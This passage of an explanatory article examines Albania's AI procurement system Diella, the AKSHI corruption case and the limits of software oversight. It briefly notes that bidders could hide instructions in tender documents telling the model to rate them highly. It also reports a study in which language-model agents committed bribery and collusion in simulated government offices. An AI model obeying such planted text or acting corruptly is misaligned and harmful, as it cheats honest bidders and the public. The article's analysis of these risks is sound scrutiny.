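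The EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy think tank, argued from the start that Diella would sort, prioritise and frame the information officials rely on, and so take countless "micro-decisions" that no politician oversees (EUISS, 2025). In the ambulance tender, the evaluators saw a ranking with A already marked as unqualified. They were free to disagree, but only if they noticed a reason to. The institute still recommended human sign-off for high-risk uses such as procurement, together with "robust" oversight, which Albania has yet to describe.

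A hypothetical example shows why it matters how often officials overrule the software. Suppose the software gives bad advice in 50 of 1,000 tenders, and officials overrule it in ten. Even if they are right all ten times, 40 bad results go through with an official's signature. If they never overrule it, all 50 go through, and the signatures affect only who takes the blame.

Officials may rarely disagree with the software because it is usually right, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that they are careless. To find out, the government could have evaluators score a sample of tenders before they see the software's ranking, then compare the two. If evaluators often disagree with the software when they work alone but almost never when they can see its ranking, they are following the software rather than checking it.

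Officials would also have good reasons to follow the software's advice. Rama's case depends partly on making the software awkward to overrule, so that a corrupt official has to leave a written trace. But an honest official who suspects a mistake would also have to write an explanation and perhaps attract suspicion, while agreeing takes only a click. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, an article for the magazine *Transitions*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Here it could easily be whoever sets up the software, because officials would have to justify rejecting its advice but not accepting it.

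Requiring officials to give reasons in both cases would correct some of that imbalance. It would also slow the process, which is a drawback for a government that has promised speed as well as honesty. But an official who has to write two sentences on why Company A was disqualified might at least call the company and ask about the debt.

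## Could such a system keep tenders honest?

Software could probably catch some kinds of tender-rigging, mainly those that leave traces in documents. It would miss others, and its warnings would help only if they reached someone with no part in the scheme. The criminal case against the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is a good test of these limits because prosecutors have described the alleged methods in unusual detail.

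### The AKSHI case

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, acted against eight suspects. A court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest at SPAK's request. SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj (also spelled Beqiri), of leading a criminal group that controlled AKSHI's tenders. The other suspects are three businessmen and a senior Tirana police officer, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

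Prosecutors accuse Karçanaj and Delibashi of acting as members of the group in denying bidders equal treatment. Agasi and Beqiraj also face accusations of money laundering, unlawful deprivation of liberty and violence against competitors.

The investigation first covered 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining servers used by important state institutions, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 it covered 19, with price ceilings totalling 5.9 billion lek, or about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The ceilings are the most the state was prepared to pay for the contracts, not an estimate of any theft. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court overturned part of that approval.

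Agasi and Beqiraj both escaped the December operation. French authorities arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi in the port city of Durrës a month later.

None of the contracts to develop Diella is among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises the findings of OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Weeks before the real investigation became public, pro-Kremlin media spread a false story that Diella itself had taken a bribe, Tirana Times reported.

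Prosecutors had indicted nobody by mid-August, and there is no sign that the case had gone to trial by early December. Karçanaj was still under investigation on 3 November. The High Court had accepted her lawyers' appeal and replaced house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The press does not appear to have reported a detailed reply from Karçanaj to the accusations.

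Rama has defended both the agency and its former director. He told Socialist members of parliament that AKSHI was a success story whose engineers had worked around the clock. "What if Linda is completely innocent?" he asked, in remarks carried by Balkanweb. He said he did not oppose an investigation but objected to the rush to arrest. He is right that house arrest does not prove guilt. The alleged methods are still a useful test for software meant to protect tenders, which should be able to deal with them whether or not they were used here.

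### What software could have caught

BIRN, another network of investigative journalists, gives the most detailed account of the methods, drawing on the court decision that ordered the arrests. It appears in Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025).

Prosecutors say that AKSHI wrote specifications to keep competitors out, often by demanding security clearances that the work did not need. It required them in a tender for the Civil Aviation Authority, although neither the data nor the site was classified. A large language model could probably notice this by comparing the requirement with those in similar tenders and asking officials which classified information the contractor would see. But AKSHI handles real secrets, so officials could easily invent an answer. AKSHI also ran some tenders entirely as state secrets, and the model could not check those unless someone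 gave it the documents.

The price ceilings had a simpler weakness, which was that officials set them by averaging estimates from the same companies that later bid. If a job is worth €1 million and three companies quote €1.8 million, €2 million and €2.2 million, the ceiling becomes €2 million, and a winning bid of €1.9 million looks like a 5% saving. Software that compared the bid only with the ceiling would not detect the inflated price.

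Software that also read company accounts might do better. Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, made almost €11 million in profit on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024, according to BIRN. A margin of about 60% is a good reason to find out how officials set the ceilings, though it does not prove fraud.

BIRN also reports that evaluators disqualified cheaper bids. The opposition Democratic Party had complained about a tender, capped at €3.8 million, to improve the civil status register. The party said AKSHI first cancelled the tender for lack of suitable bids, then chose Soft & Solution at €3.1 million in October 2024 and disqualified two other companies. Software could easily find this pattern because all of it is in the tender record.

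Such a system would have more trouble deciding whether the disqualifications were justified. If a specification demands a needless clearance, a bidder without that clearance does fail to meet the specification. Software that applied the specification strictly would reject an honest bidder on those grounds more consistently than a corrupt committee would.

Staged competition is harder to detect. SPAK says that some suspects took part in tenders only for show or issued invoices for services they had not provided. Software could search for bidders with the same owners or address, for identical passages in their documents, and for companies that keep losing to the same rival. The company files planned for the new system would help. But when investigators visited the offices of Agasi's company, EA Solutions, they found another company there and staff who said they worked for Soft & Solution, which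 no tender document would have revealed.

The most serious allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a businessman who offered competitive prices and repeatedly appealed against AKSHI's decisions. According to BIRN, men posing as investigators abducted him on 12 August 2025, drove him to an old road outside Tirana and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his appeals. OCCRP reported that the appeals concerned more than a dozen tenders.

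Software could flag that one company withdrew so many complaints, but it could not determine why. If an official asked, a frightened man might say he had changed his mind. It would probably help more to change the rules so that the Public Procurement Commission could finish examining a complaint after it was withdrawn, because there would be less to gain from kidnapping the person who made it.

Prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and tender documents would contain no trace of those.

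Even where software could have raised a warning, someone would have had to act on it. If AKSHI had run the software, the warnings would probably have gone to its own managers, two of whom are now suspects.

### Decisions above the tender

Some alleged rigging starts with politicians. On 16 November 2026, SPAK sent its case against the former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, and 27 others to the special court, according to Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026). The case concerns ten tenders that allegedly cost the state more than 5 billion lek, roughly €50 million, according to Balkanweb's *Dërgoi për gjykim Belinda Ballukun dhe 27 të pandehurit e tjerë*. Balluku has denied wrongdoing.

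On 5 December, SPAK announced the arrest of Artan Gaçi, a former member of parliament, and measures against his wife, the former defence minister Olta Xhaçka. It alleges more than €2 million in bribes over tenders at the defence ministry, according to Gazeta Korrieri's *SPAK zbardh akuzat zyrtare ndaj Olta Xhaçkës dhe bashkëshortit* (2026). No court has decided either case.

If a minister told officials who should win a tender, the officials could prepare every document to fit. The software would then receive a consistent file with a plausible specification and a winner who met it. Moving tenders from the ministries to the Central Purchasing Operator might do more than the software to limit such pressure, provided that ministers could not pressure the Operator too.

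### Who could change the software?

Someone can bribe or threaten the people who run Diella, even if software itself is immune, as Rama argues in its favour. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker pointed out in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. The *New York Times*, in a report translated by Alfapress, asked whether someone could program Diella to ignore evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate data. Andi Hoxhaj, the governance specialist, answered that "only time will tell".

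The most obvious way to rig such a system is to change its instructions. A large language model follows written instructions from its operator, and one added line could make it treat a security clearance as essential. The scores would then look consistent to anyone who had not seen the line. Bidders could also hide text in their documents instructing the model to rate them highly. Developers have only imperfect defences against this.

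Bad data could do as much damage as tampering. The planned system would probably base its price ceilings partly on past contracts. If companies inflated those prices, as prosecutors allege happened at AKSHI, the software would treat the inflated prices as normal. It could also copy needless requirements from old specifications.

People with access to the system can also corrupt a tender. Someone who can read bids before the deadline can tell a favored bidder what price to beat, and someone who can edit the logs can hide the leak. This is possible in an ordinary electronic tender, but a central system would give the same few administrators access to many more tenders.

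The government could reduce these risks by giving an independent body, such as the state auditors, its own copy of the instructions and logs. No single official should be able to change either. The auditors could also run the software on the 19 AKSHI tenders, mixed with ordinary ones, and see which it flagged. If it passed most of the suspect tenders without a warning, the auditors would have little reason to trust it with new ones.

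### Red flags and Rama's figures

Specialists already use red flags, such as a single bid, to look for corruption. *Validating corruption risk measures* (Gnaldi and Del Sarto, 2023) lists several others: contracts awarded without open competition, very short deadlines, unusually quick decisions, and criteria that are hard to measure. A single bid may mean that officials scared competitors away, or that only one company in the country makes the product.

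Red flags are also hard to check, because court judgments cover only a small part of corruption and often come years later. Some researchers have tested other red flags by how well they predict single bids, but this assumes that a single bid is a sign of corruption. Gnaldi and Del Sarto instead tested 15 indicators on Italian contract data to see which ones went together. They found separate groups that measured different risks, so a good result on one indicator does not rule out trouble on another.

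This matters for the figures Rama gave in November 2026 on single bids, contracts without competition and SIGMA's score. According to the Media and Information Agency, he also said that small and medium-sized companies won 93% of Albanian contracts, compared with 46% in the EU.

Rama cited the European Commission's Public Procurement Data Space for his claim that Albania has fewer single bids than the EU. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same kinds of contracts, and he did not show in his speech that they do. It is also unclear whether his figures include tenders that AKSHI and others ran as state secrets.

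The figure for small companies is weak evidence that contracts are open to everyone, because a small circle of well-connected companies could win most of them and still produce a figure like Rama's. Soft & Solution's revenue of €18 million would fit the EU's definition of a medium-sized company, which allows up to €50 million in turnover and fewer than 250 staff. Rama also acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure.

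As far as the public record shows, Diella has not evaluated any real tenders, so none of these figures can measure its effect. The fall in contracts awarded without competition began long before Diella existed, and SIGMA's score covers the whole procurement system. If the figures improve in 2027, the reason could be the new purchasing model and the training from UNOPS. To measure Diella's effect, the government could use it in a randomly chosen half of similar tenders, then compare prices and the number of successful complaints between the two halves.

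Such a system should not rely on the number of bids. Suppose 23 of 100 tenders draw a single bid, and eight of those are rigged. If each of the eight winners persuades a friend to submit a losing bid, the single-bid rate falls to 15%, but the same companies win at the same prices. Software that flagged every tender with only one bid would give these companies a reason to arrange losing bids.

### A more modest use

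Brazil's model is more limited than Rama's. A tool called Alice searches tender documents for signs of irregularities and alerts auditors, who decide whether to investigate. The country's Comptroller General made Alice available to states and municipalities in 2024, according to an announcement cited in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026).

Alice does not pick winners, so a mistake wastes some of an auditor's time rather than losing a company a contract. Its alerts also go to people outside the office that runs the tender, which would have mattered a great deal at AKSHI. The number of alerts is a poor measure of success. Better measures are how many alerts auditors confirm and how many rigged tenders the tool misses, although the misses are much harder to count.

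The strongest case for AI in procurement is that auditors cannot read every tender, and software can help them choose which to read. Italy's anti-corruption authority has built a system that uses red flags to measure risk in this way. Albania could do the same without appointing an AI minister, creating an avatar or changing who makes the decisions.

Specialists have been more cautious about Diella because they know so little about it. The Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes openness in public contracts, complained in *Contracts, Data and Investigations* of "very little transparency" about the data Diella analyses. Anti-corruption researchers at U4 also wrote that the full extent of Diella's abilities was unknown.

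### When AI agents hold office

Rama's argument that Diella has no cousins holds only if software without personal ties will behave honestly. Vedanta and Kumaraguru tested how AI agents behave in simulated public offices. In each simulation, a language model played 21 to 28 government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament. The agents had goals and powers and could respond to each other's actions.

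The researchers tested six models in three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. The communist system concentrated power at the top, the socialist one combined an elected government with planning and several oversight bodies, and the federal one separated the branches of government. All three were simplified templates that did not represent real countries. The researchers ran each combination of model and system eight to twelve times.

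A different language model then checked 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of abuse, including bribery and collusion in procurement. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it flagged at least one segment for "core corruption", meaning a direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
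| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this, but results in the socialist column range from 0% to 100% across models, so the choice of model clearly matters too.

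The numbers are also imprecise. With ten runs, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The federal system had the most agents, which probably made its transcripts longer, and a longer transcript has more chances to include a bad segment. Human annotators checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's positive findings. The judge missed about a quarter of the cases the humans identified.

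The results also call for caution because the models were playing characters in a political simulation and had been trained on many stories about corrupt governments. A model that checks tax certificates has far less room to invent a conspiracy. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often Diella would cheat, but it does undermine the idea that software is honest because it has no relatives to favour. Its recommendation to test such systems under pressure before giving them authority is sensible, and the tests would cost far less than a rigged motorway contract.

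### Is Diella a screen for corruption?

Some critics think Diella was never meant to keep tenders honest. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls it a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. The AKSHI case makes this charge more plausible than when the opposition first made it, because the people who built Diella are now suspects.

Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, has accused Agasi of acting as an intermediary between criminal groups and Prime Minister Rama. Agasi has denied this, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, and the claim is not part of SPAK's case.

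No public evidence shows that the government created Diella to hide the alleged scheme. The disputed civil register contract dates from 2024, before Diella existed even as a chatbot, and the alleged kidnapping took place a month before Diella joined the cabinet. Diella's fame did not protect anyone either, since SPAK acted three months after the appointment, and it probably made the case better known abroad.

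A weaker version of the charge is more convincing. The government could have used Diella to look serious about corruption while leaving the old weaknesses in place, whether or not anyone planned it. The government replies that Diella's decisions will be open to audit. Hoxhaj said in its defence that it had not interfered in the AKSHI investigation, and saw the exposure of the officials as a sign that it accepted there was a problem. Rama's complaints about the arrests make that a little less reassuring, and the promise of audits is hard to assess until the government says who the auditors will be and what they will be allowed to see.
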